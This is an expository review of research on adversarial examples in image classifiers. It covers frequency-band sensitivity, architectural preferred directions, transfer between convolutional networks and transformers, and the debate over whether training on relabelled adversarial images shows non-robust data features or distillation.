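Because the network design and the type of training stayed the same, the shift in the margins must come from the data. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of datasets. The lower accuracy on flipped ImageNet suggests that the network design also matters, since a learner with no preference among directions would do equally well on both versions. However, the researchers stopped training on flipped ImageNet early to save computation, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

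### Filtering frequencies out

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also filtered the high frequencies out of the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16, and trained a DenseNet-121 on the result. Its margins at high frequencies were much larger than an ordinary network's, and its accuracy on unfiltered test images was 89.7%, only about three points below the ordinary network's. The ordinary network classified just 27.5% of filtered images correctly, because it had learned to use the high frequencies that filtering removed.

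The sensitivity also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary trained network on filtered images for a few epochs. They also trained a network on two copies of CIFAR-10, one with only low frequencies and one with only high ones. It classified 57.3% of the high-frequency test images correctly. After further training on the low-frequency copy alone, this fell to 10.0%, which is chance. When they added the high-frequency copy back to the training data, it recovered to 59.1%. Networks seem to keep a decision boundary in a frequency band only while it helps classify the training data.

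The MNIST experiment complicates this account. The researchers removed the lowest 14 by 14 frequencies from the digits and trained a ResNet-18 on what was left. It was 98.7% accurate on test digits filtered the same way, so the high frequencies are almost enough to identify a digit. Yet ordinary MNIST networks have large margins at high frequencies, so they make little use of this information. The data contain two sets of patterns that would each be enough, and ordinary training favours the low-frequency set. A defender of the dataset-statistics view therefore has to appeal to inductive bias again.

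Results from adversarial training suggest caution in inferring a network's sensitivity from a perturbation's spectrum. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations had almost all their energy at low frequencies, but the network's margins grew most at high frequencies.

### Directions that an architecture prefers

The same group also ran something close to the reverse of the flipping experiment. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built many artificial datasets of small grey images that differed only in the direction carrying the label:

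$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + \text{noise at right angles to } v$$

Here v is a single wave and y is +1 or −1. These tasks are equally hard for a learner without preferred directions, and a straight boundary solves all of them. Modern convolutional networks fitted nearly all the training images whichever wave carried the label. On new images, they did well for some waves and badly for others, and logistic regression did better.

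Pooling, the step in which a network merges neighbouring values, was a major cause. Averaging the pixels of the earlier example in pairs turns the shading perturbation into (0.02, −0.02) but the alternating one into (0, 0), erasing it. A network can preserve the alternating pattern by filtering the image before it pools, but it has to learn the right filter during training. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, accuracy became about equal across frequencies.

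Convolution also contributes to the wave-like form of adversarial perturbations. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) proves that a stack of linear convolutional layers is most sensitive to a single Fourier wave if the layers do not shrink the image and treat its edges as joined. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so it changes the strength of a wave but not its frequency. The most damaging perturbation is therefore the wave that the layers amplify most. Training affects which wave that is, but the architecture determines that it is a wave.

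To find an architecture's general preferences, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated which input directions most affect the output of untrained networks with random weights. They call the ordered list of these directions the architecture's neural anisotropy directions. The list differs between architectures and does not simply run from low to high frequencies. For a ResNet-18, each of the first few directions combines many separate frequencies. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes a later hypothesis that these preferences roughly persist through training.

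These preferences also affect learning on photographs. The researchers planted a signal in the CIFAR-10 training images that was sufficient to identify the class, then tested a ResNet-18 on normal images without it. When the signal lay along one of the architecture's most preferred directions, test accuracy was very low because the network had relied on the signal and ignored most of the photograph. When it lay along one of the least preferred directions, the network learned to classify normal images almost as well as usual. The signal was the same size and equally predictive in both cases, so the architecture determined whether the network used it.

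They also reversed CIFAR-10 images along the list of preferred directions. Networks still fitted the training data but were significantly less accurate on test images. The cosine flip had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only one or two points, so frequency is at best a rough guide to what an architecture learns easily.

### Transfer between networks with different spectra

If architectures are vulnerable to different frequencies, perturbations might transfer poorly between them even when they are trained on the same images. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples are effective against convolutional networks, and the low and middle frequencies against transformers.

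Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, measured both the frequency spectra of models' gradients and how well perturbations transferred between models. On ImageNet, the gradient of a ResNet-50 had 1.75 times as much energy at high frequencies as at low ones, while the ratio for the transformer ViT-B/16 was 0.88. They then computed perturbations on the ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255. The attacks included a standard iterative method with momentum and a method that smoothed the gradients, which suppresses high frequencies.

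| Target | Type | Standard attack | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither | 37.2% | 34.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 29.3% | 29.3% |

The standard attack transferred much better to the convolutional targets, which is consistent with a mismatch in frequencies. Smoothing lowered transfer to these targets by 13 to 15 points and made no difference for ViT-B/16, which suggests that fine detail helps attacks transfer between convolutional networks. But smoothing also lowered transfer to Swin-T, another transformer, by 14 points. The success rates may also include images that the targets already misclassified, because the researchers checked only that the ResNet-50 classified the originals correctly.

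A mismatch in frequencies probably explains only part of the gap. Wang, Gao and Xu designed an attack to balance the two bands, but it raised the success rate against ViT-B/16 only from 29.3% to 34.8%. Their ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 also differ in many ways besides frequency preference, including how they combine information from distant parts of an image.

Perturbations that transfer widely may tend to be low-frequency. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports this, based on 100 images, for an attack that transfers strongly across architectures. The attack creates perturbations with an image-generating network that favours smooth changes, so their low frequencies may be a by-product of the method rather than the reason they transfer. *Frame the adversary* (2026) still treats whether and how attacks should rely on particular frequencies as an open question.

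### How little a shared band implies

Two networks may be vulnerable in the same frequency band without sharing a weakness. The low band that Sharma and colleagues used has 49,152 dimensions (128 by 128 waves in each of three colours), so two perturbations chosen at random within it would typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√49,152, or 0.005. They would be almost at right angles, so one network's perturbation could leave the other's answer unchanged. Even if the perturbations did transfer, the networks could be responding to the same patterns through different internal features, as in the earlier example of fur.

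Conversely, two networks can have the same internal activations and be vulnerable in different bands. Suppose that a fully connected network has first-layer weights W, and let F be the matrix that flips an image's frequencies. A second network with first-layer weights WF⁻¹ and identical later layers responds to the flipped image exactly as the first responds to the original:

$$(W F^{-1})(F x) = W x$$

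The two networks have identical hidden activations, yet a weakness to low-frequency perturbations in one corresponds to a weakness to high-frequency perturbations in the other. The flipping experiment therefore shows that the data determine where perturbations lie in the spectrum, but it doesn't show whether the networks' internal features match.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins, not transfer, but their flipped datasets could be used to test transfer directly. One could compute an L2 perturbation on a network trained on ordinary images, flip its frequencies, and add it to a flipped image shown to a network trained on flipped images. If the architecture had no preferred directions, the flipped perturbation should transfer about as often as the original does between two networks trained on ordinary images. Any shortfall would show how much ordinary transfer depends on architectural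 preferences that suit the frequencies of real photographs.

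## Training on adversarial images with changed labels

Adversarial perturbations look like noise to people, but those that transfer must contain something that other networks respond to. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations also contain patterns that predict the labels of ordinary images. They trained a new network on adversarial images whose labels all looked wrong to people, then measured its accuracy on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

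### Building the relabelled dataset

The experiment has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the source, on the original training images. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50.
2. Choose a new class for each training image.
3. Use PGD to perturb the image towards that class, so that the source assigns it there.
4. Replace the image's label with the new class.
5. Train a new network, the student, from scratch on the relabelled images.
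6. Test the student on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, they ran 100 steps of PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image, changes each color value by a little over 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, which groups some of the original classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

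The new classes were chosen in two ways. Under random relabelling, an image of a cat may get any label. Under fixed relabelling, each class becomes the next one in the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog".

| Student's training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
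| Adversarial images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on restricted ImageNet. The students also scored 55% with random relabelling and 44% with fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, so the result does not depend on quirks of the original test images.

### Why fixed relabelling is the stronger test

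With random labels, an image's visible content is almost useless for predicting its label, so the student has little to learn from except the perturbations. Fixed labels can be predicted perfectly from the visible content, but a student that learned to label everything that looks like a cat "deer" would fit its training set and then get every ordinary cat wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the student had to learn from the perturbations even though a much more obvious pattern was available.

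Ilyas and colleagues also scored the student against test labels shifted by the same rule, to measure how far it had followed each kind of pattern. It gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of the test images. The outcome reversed when they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network. The student trained on these images with fixed labels gave the correct label for 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Such small perturbations rarely change an adversarially trained network's answer, so they carry little information about the new class.

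The earlier two-Gaussian example shows how a student can learn the right answer from wrong labels. If we swap every label and move every point by 0.2 towards its new class, along the weights (1, 40), the points now labelled positive move from around (−1, −0.1) to around (−0.995, 0.1). The best classifier for the relabelled points has weights of about (−1, 40). It has learned the robust first coordinate backwards and the fragile second coordinate correctly. Because it relies mostly on the second, it still classifies about 91% of unaltered points correctly.

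If the points had moved by only 0.05, the second coordinate would also have kept its original sign. The student would have learned both coordinates backwards and been right about 2% of the time. In this example, the student usually learns nothing useful from a perturbation too weak to fool the source.

Later experiments reproduced the result, but the accuracies vary a lot. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, compared three kinds of perturbation, including one that changes only a few pixels:

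| Dataset | Labels | Few pixels | L2 limit | L∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 54.9% | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 16.8% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| MNIST | Random | 28.4% | 92.9% | 89.1% |
| MNIST | Fixed | 0.7% | 38.4% | 10.3% |

With fixed labels, students learned much less from MNIST perturbations than from CIFAR-10 ones, and for two of the three kinds they did no better than guessing. This may be because digit shapes are so easy to learn that students learn little from the perturbations.

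### Robust patterns that leak into the perturbations

Random relabelling has a weakness. The perturbation could carry faint traces of robust patterns, and the student could learn from those. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a pattern f that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. This pattern is clearly robust. Under random relabelling, the four combinations are equally common:

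| Image | New label | f before the attack | f after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −1 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1 | −1.1 |

Before the attack, f averages zero for both labels. Afterwards, it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A student that learns this slight correlation gives f a small positive weight, which is enough to classify every ordinary cat and dog correctly. Fixed relabelling leaves only the two middle rows, where f strongly indicates the wrong label.

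Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a student could learn this way. He took the ten linear functions of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Because they are linear, he could prove that they were robust to perturbations of L2 size 0.25. He trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten functions. The new classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling.

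Robust patterns therefore explain part of the result for random labels. Comparing the 23.5% with the 63.3% for CIFAR-10, leakage would account for about a quarter of the student's advantage over guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the accuracy for restricted ImageNet. The estimate of a quarter is a weak lower bound, since a deep network could find robust patterns that no linear function captures. The control with an adversarially trained source also suggests some leakage, because a student trained on its perturbations with random labels still reached 25.2% accuracy.

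With fixed labels, the robust functions did worse than guessing, so Goh concludes that non-robust patterns plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues reply that leakage was one of their main reasons for including the fixed-label version. They now treat the random-label version as evidence only that PGD changes real patterns in the images and that networks can learn from images that look mislabelled.

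The same caution applies to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment on five collections of medical images using only random labels. Students reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the accuracy on tissue slides may come from leakage. The X-ray result may be stronger than it looks, because with only two classes, the relabelling was in effect fixed if the random class had to differ from the true one.

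Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. Students trained on these images were 28% to 33% accurate on MNIST and 26% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10. Using noise rules out clues in the background of the original images, such as a horse standing behind a frog, but not leakage in Goh's sense, since the perturbation itself can carry a robust pattern.

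### Architectures that learn more are easier to fool

To connect these results to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images made with the ResNet-50. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled networks of the same five architectures trained on the original data. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the relabelled images. The same trend appeared when they counted only attacks that produced the intended class, a check Nakkiran had suggested.

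One would expect this if transfer happens because models use the same non-robust patterns. An architecture that readily learns the patterns in the ResNet-50's perturbations probably also learns them from ordinary photographs, and so becomes vulnerable to them.

But the experiment compared only five architectures, and they differ in many ways. Those most like a ResNet-50 might develop similar internal features, which could explain both why they learn best from its perturbations and why they are fooled most by them. The experiment did not measure internal similarity or hold it constant.

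Learning from the relabelled images also shows only that an architecture can use a pattern when the training set makes it useful, whereas an ordinary network's vulnerability to those images shows that it does use the pattern. In the frequency experiments, a network could identify MNIST digits almost perfectly from their high frequencies, yet ordinary MNIST networks made little use of them. Fixed relabelling narrows this gap because it makes the perturbations compete with the visible content, but it still differs from ordinary training, where the visible content and the non-robust patterns agree.

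### Perturbations that fool only one network

If transfer and learnability have the same cause, perturbations that do not transfer should teach a student nothing about ordinary images. Nakkiran tested this with the modified attack described earlier. To push an image x from its true class y to a chosen class t, the attack lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where f is the source, f₁ to f₁₀ are the ten other networks, and L is the loss. Ordinary PGD uses only the first term. Adding the second, which keeps the other networks on the correct class, cut transfer to a new network from more than 50% to less than 2%.

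Nakkiran then built fixed-label training sets from both kinds of perturbation and trained a student on each.

| Perturbations | Student gives the correct label | Student gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified attack, L∞ limit | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified attack, L2 limit | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The students trained on non-transferring perturbations learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, so they scored far below the 10% expected from guessing.

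Part of this failure may come from the second term of the loss, which rewards changes that make the true class clearer to the other ten networks. The modified images may therefore show their original class more strongly than untouched images do, making the shifted labels even easier to learn. Random labels avoid this problem because the original class is then almost useless for predicting the label. Crawford and colleagues tested random labels, using four other networks instead of ten, and the student was 11.3% accurate, about the same as guessing. Non-transferring perturbations thus seem to contain hardly anything useful on ordinary images.

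These perturbations may still contain something a student can learn. If the source model puts a large weight on some useless quantity, all its perturbations towards "deer" might push that quantity the same way. A student could learn this pattern and fit its training set, but gain nothing on ordinary photographs, where the quantity is unrelated to the class. The experiments measure only whether a student learns something useful from the perturbations, not whether it can learn anything from them.

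Engstrom and colleagues argue that this failure to learn strengthens the link between transfer and useful patterns. When they added Nakkiran's non-transferring dataset to their plot of the five architectures, the new point fell close to the existing trend line. This tests the link in a way that comparing architectures could not, because the perturbations changed while the type of network stayed the same.

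Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD fit another part of their argument less well. They point out that their student followed the perturbations more than the visible content (43.7% against 16.2%), and take this as evidence against the idea that PGD merely leaks a few useful patterns. Nakkiran's L∞ student followed the visible content more, giving the shifted label far more often than the correct one. He used 10 steps of PGD where they used 100, and different perturbation limits, so which pattern dominates seems to depend on the details of the attack.

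Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, described earlier, shows that bugs can make a network fragile even when the data have no non-robust patterns in any intuitive sense. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to change its output steeply between a mislabelled white square and its almost identical neighbours. The network becomes fragile only if the data have both pixel noise and wrong labels.

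Nakkiran did not test whether perturbations transfer between networks trained on the squares. They might, if the networks saw the same mislabelled images and these distorted their decision boundaries in the same places. Transfer would then come from chance errors in the shared training sample, and a student would learn nothing useful from the perturbations. Networks trained on separate samples should then share far fewer weaknesses, as Szegedy and colleagues found with the two halves of MNIST.

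### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to estimate how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. For each attacked network, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. They then compared this average for an original image with the average for its perturbed version:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary images of the two classes}}$$

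JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and f̄ is the average output of the four networks. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs as much as replacing the image with a real one of the target class would. A score near 0 means the perturbation barely changed their outputs, so it probably exploits a bug in the attacked network.

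The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet50s, and the networks for SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, were ResNet18s.

| L∞ limit | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | SVHN, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% |
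| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – |

Bugs therefore made up most of the successful attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at the smallest limit and almost none at 8/255, a common limit in research. This may help explain why very small perturbations transfer poorly. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change to the image, but when the limit is large enough, PGD mostly finds weaknesses that the other networks share. Crawford and colleagues suggest that useful patterns shape the loss throughout training, so the gradient tends to point towards them.

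The shares depend on the cut-off. At a limit of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, but only 23.1% scored below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues say the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

They also found a difference that does not rely on the score. During training, they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to use patterns that survive such changes. When they applied the same changes to adversarial images made with a limit of 16/255, ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made with Nakkiran's method went back to their original label 85.7% of the time.

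The two kinds also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. SAM cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a limit of 1/255. But the average L2 change needed to disturb patterns shared with the other networks stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. SAM seems to remove bugs without making the shared patterns more robust.

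None of this shows that transferable perturbations work by using statistics of the data, because the score is built on that assumption. Crawford and colleagues count a perturbation as using "data features" when it transfers to the other networks. A useful pattern in the data would raise the score, but so would a shared arrangement of internal features or a flaw that the networks' common architecture causes in all of them.

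### The same images, learned in a different way

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that the useful patterns in perturbations do not belong to the data alone. If they did, any good learner should be able to use them. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. After training each network without labels, they trained a linear classifier on top of it using labelled images.

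Their training images came from the other construction by Ilyas and colleagues, which alters an image until a network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a different image. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning from images made with a robust network reached 79% of the accuracy it reached when trained on the original photographs. With images made with a non-robust network, the figure was 43%, and for the worst of the four methods it was 31%.

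Attacks likewise transferred well between supervised networks of three different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to a training method rather than "real" features.

The learning result is weaker evidence than the transfer result. Without labels, nothing in training favors a faint pattern that predicts the class over the much stronger visible content of the image, which in these datasets is unrelated to the class. This alone may explain the method's failure. The transfer experiment avoids this problem because it used networks trained on ordinary photographs. It shows that sharing a dataset is often not enough for transfer, and that the training objective has a large effect on which weaknesses a network acquires. Defenders of the dataset-statistics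 view can attribute this to inductive bias, while defenders of the internal-feature view can say that different objectives produce different internal features.

### Why learnability fits both explanations

The dataset-statistics view explains the relabelling results directly. Perturbations contain patterns that predict labels in the data, students learn these patterns, and other networks are fooled because they learned them from the original images. Kumano and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, two classes and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. In that setting, the best perturbation of L2 size ε for pushing an image towards label t, which is +1 or −1, is

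$$\eta = \epsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}$$

where x_k and y_k are the training images and their labels, and the λ_k are positive weights. The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, added for one class and subtracted for the other. It may look like noise, but it is made entirely of the data.

They also worked out what a student learns from the relabelled images. Its answer for a new image z has the same sign as

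$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\,(x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k\,(x_k \cdot z)}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}$$

where t_n is the new label of image n and the λ′_n are the student's own weights. The first term comes from the visible images with their changed labels, and the second comes from the perturbations. The second always has the same sign as the source's own answer. If the labels are random, the contributions to the first term tend to cancel, so with enough images the perturbations win for most inputs. If the labels are all swapped, the first term pulls towards the wrong answer and the perturbations have to outweigh it.

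The proof covers only perturbations much smaller than researchers normally use, and its main result concerns random labels. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) extends the argument to any data distribution but assumes very wide networks. Both proofs are about the function a network computes and do not require the source and the student to have matching internal features. The two-Gaussian student learns from the perturbations even though it has no hidden layer.

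The internal-feature view can also explain why students learn, but only with an extra assumption. In the earlier example with four classes in two dimensions, the best attack on model A from class 1 to class 2 was ε(−1, 1, 1, −1). It raised the evidence for class 3 only because A stores class 3 opposite class 1. A student trained on such inputs would learn to treat evidence for class 3 as evidence for class 2. This helps on ordinary inputs only if evidence for classes 2 and 3 tends to appear together.

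If interference were arbitrary, a perturbation could fool every network with the same arrangement of features and still teach a student little about ordinary inputs. The success of fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet is therefore evidence that much of what PGD exploits in image classifiers is not arbitrary interference. This result is compatible with a version of the internal-feature view in which networks represent features that occur together in overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found in their text autoencoders. An attack targeting "deer" would then activate many features that often accompany deer, and a student could learn to recognise deer from them.

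The student's success does not show whether it rebuilt the source's internal features or detects the same input patterns through different ones, as in the earlier example of fur. None of these experiments compared the two models' internal features. A further experiment could train many students of one architecture on the same relabelled images, with a penalty like Wiedeman and Wang's that pushes some of them away from the source's internal features. If those students learned as much about ordinary images as the others, then learning from perturbations would not require matching internal features.

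## What a student learns from another model's wrong labels

Students trained on relabelled adversarial images can classify ordinary photographs, but it is unclear whether they have recovered statistics of the original photographs or copied the source network's particular features. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that they copy the source network, and shows that a student can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed.

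### Learning from a weak model's mistakes

Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test images. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 unaltered images it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained from random weights on only these images and labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

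The two-Gaussian example from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the source uses only the second coordinate and is right 97.7% of the time, and we keep only the points it gets wrong, with the labels it gave them. Each label still matches the sign of the second coordinate, so a student can learn the source's rule from these points, but the first coordinate now usually points to the other class. The method that gave weights of (1, 40) for the original data gives about (−1, 65) for these points. A student with those weights has learned the first coordinate backwards, yet it is right about 95% of the time on ordinary points.

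In another experiment, Wallace tested the student on a kind of image it had never seen. He trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, then used it to label the clothing images in FashionMNIST, so a dress might be labeled "8". The student, a new network trained on the clothing images with these labels, classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing images to have the same mean and variance as MNIST.

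Wallace interprets these results as distillation, in which a student learns to imitate another model's outputs. Under this interpretation, the labels carry information about the first network into the training set. The clothing experiment is hard to explain otherwise, because nothing in a picture of a dress indicates what an 8 looks like.

Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, assign the new labels at random or by a fixed rule, so the labels alone contain no information about the source model. Any information about the source that reaches the student must come from the perturbations. Wallace treats both cases as distillation because in both the student trains on inputs paired with the labels that the source would give them.

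He also gives a small example with perturbations, in which he placed 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network until it classified all of them correctly. He then perturbed the points, kept those that now fooled the network, and trained a new network on them with the wrong labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, which guessing would achieve only about 1% of the time. Because the labels were random, no pattern in the underlying distribution could predict them, so the new network must have recovered something the first had memorised about those particular points.

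### Is distillation a rival explanation?

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues point out that students with other architectures also learn from the relabelled images, and their weights cannot simply come to match the source's. The students must therefore be learning the source's features, which helps on new images only if those features are useful. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that Wallace's weak network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a frog. A student that learns this association from the mislabelled horse will also classify many real frogs correctly.

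This argument seems correct within its scope. If the source in the two-Gaussian example had relied on a coordinate unrelated to the label, its mistakes would have taught the student to use that coordinate and to use both informative ones with the wrong sign, so the student would have done worse than guessing. Accuracy on new images reflects only the part of the source's behaviour that also holds in the data. Distillation and the dataset-statistics view can both be true, because the first describes how the information reaches the student and the second describes what that information is about.

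Engstrom and colleagues also reject a stronger claim, that a student will recover any model if it sees enough inputs labelled as that model would label them. The claim holds for a linear classifier, which a few well-chosen points can determine, but deep networks are far more flexible. Engstrom and colleagues cite an earlier failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. They also cite Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations. The source model also assigns the perturbed images their new labels, yet students learned nothing useful from them.

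Nakkiran's result shows that agreement with the source is not enough, but it doesn't show whether students of ordinary PGD images learn a general pattern or the source's own version of it. The students' accuracy can't tell us which they learn, but their mistakes might. Wallace's source misclassified 36.9% of test images. A student that copied it should repeat those particular mistakes more often than an equally accurate network trained independently on correct labels.

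### What the theory says a student recovers

According to the formula of Kumano and colleagues given earlier, the student gives the same answers as the source, right or wrong, wherever the perturbations outweigh the visible content of the relabelled images. They also work out when this happens for random labels, with d input values and N training images. For a new image that weakly resembles all the training images, the influence of the visible content is at most of order d/N and that of the perturbations is of order d/√N, so the perturbations outweigh the visible content once N is large enough. For an image that strongly resembles a few training images and is almost unrelated to the rest, both influences can be of order d/N, and the student may follow the wrong labels of those few images instead. Test images are seldom near-copies of training images, so the student should usually agree with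 the source.

For perturbations added to random noise, Kumano and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with high probability, the student agrees with the source on any given input. But the proof holds only if d exceeds the square of the number of noise images, so CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, would allow only 55. For perturbed photographs, the size limit mentioned earlier is of order √(d/N), whereas researchers normally use sizes of order √d. With 50,000 images, those sizes are about 224 times larger than the limit, ignoring constants. The theorems show that learning from perturbations is possible, but they don't cover the experiments that prompted them.

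One of their own experiments bears directly on what the student recovers. The source's training data were random noise with random labels, so the distribution contained no predictive pattern at all. Kumano and colleagues computed perturbations on this source, added them to 10,000 new noise images, and trained a student on the result. They then tested the student on the source's training data:

| Input dimensions | Student trained on noise with perturbations | Student trained on noise alone |
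|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 49% |
| 500 | 69% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

The student recovered labels that the source had only memorised. As in Wallace's example with 32 points, the perturbations carried information specific to one training sample, so both networks could only have guessed on new data from the same distribution. The CIFAR-10 students, however, correctly classified photographs that neither they nor the source had seen. Some of what they learned must therefore hold across the data distribution, even if they learned it by copying the source.

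### Students that learn by other methods

Li and colleagues, who tested non-robust patterns on networks trained without labels, judge a pattern g by its worst result over the training methods T:

$$\min_T \frac{U(g, T)}{U(T)}$$

U(g, T) is a network's accuracy when trained by method T on images made to contain only that pattern, and U(T) is its accuracy when trained on the original photographs. For non-robust patterns on CIFAR-10, this score is the 31% reported earlier. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, supervised training on the non-robust images reached 64.5% of its usual accuracy, but diffusion reached only 14.1%. On the robust images, supervised training reached 88.0% and diffusion reached 86.1%.

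Li and colleagues base their argument against non-robust patterns on these low scores. But Ilyas and colleagues defined a pattern's usefulness as its correlation with the label, which is the same however a network learns, so the scores measure something different. The low scores show that some training methods can miss a pattern that predicts the label in the data.

As noted earlier, methods that learn without labels have little reason to notice a faint pattern beneath a visible photograph. Li and colleagues ran a reverse test that partly avoids this problem. They attacked networks trained without labels, starting from random noise instead of photographs, and used the resulting images to train new networks. These are the new networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10:

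| Method of the attacked network | Supervised student | Contrastive student | Masked-image student | Diffusion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked image modelling | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

In each row, the student that shared the attacked network's training method did best, though only barely in the second. The supervised students learned little, even though they had labels and the images contained no photograph to compete with the perturbation. The noise may have been an obstacle, since Kumano and colleagues found that supervised students learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from perturbed noise even when the source was supervised. When Li and colleagues started from photographs instead, the gap was smaller but in the same direction: on images made with the contrastive network,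 a supervised student reached 22.2% accuracy and a contrastive one reached 41.8%.

How poorly attacks transfer between training methods depends partly on what the attack tries to change. In one comparison, classification accuracy was 78.5% without an attack. An attack that raised the contrastive loss lowered accuracy only to 70.3%, one that pushed the encoder's output away from its original value lowered it to 33.2%, and one that targeted the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the divide between training methods is not absolute.

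A supervised student and a supervised source share a task as well as photographs, since both learn to separate the same ten classes. The success of relabelled images across architectures therefore shows that the patterns are not specific to one network, but it does not show that every learner would find them in the data.

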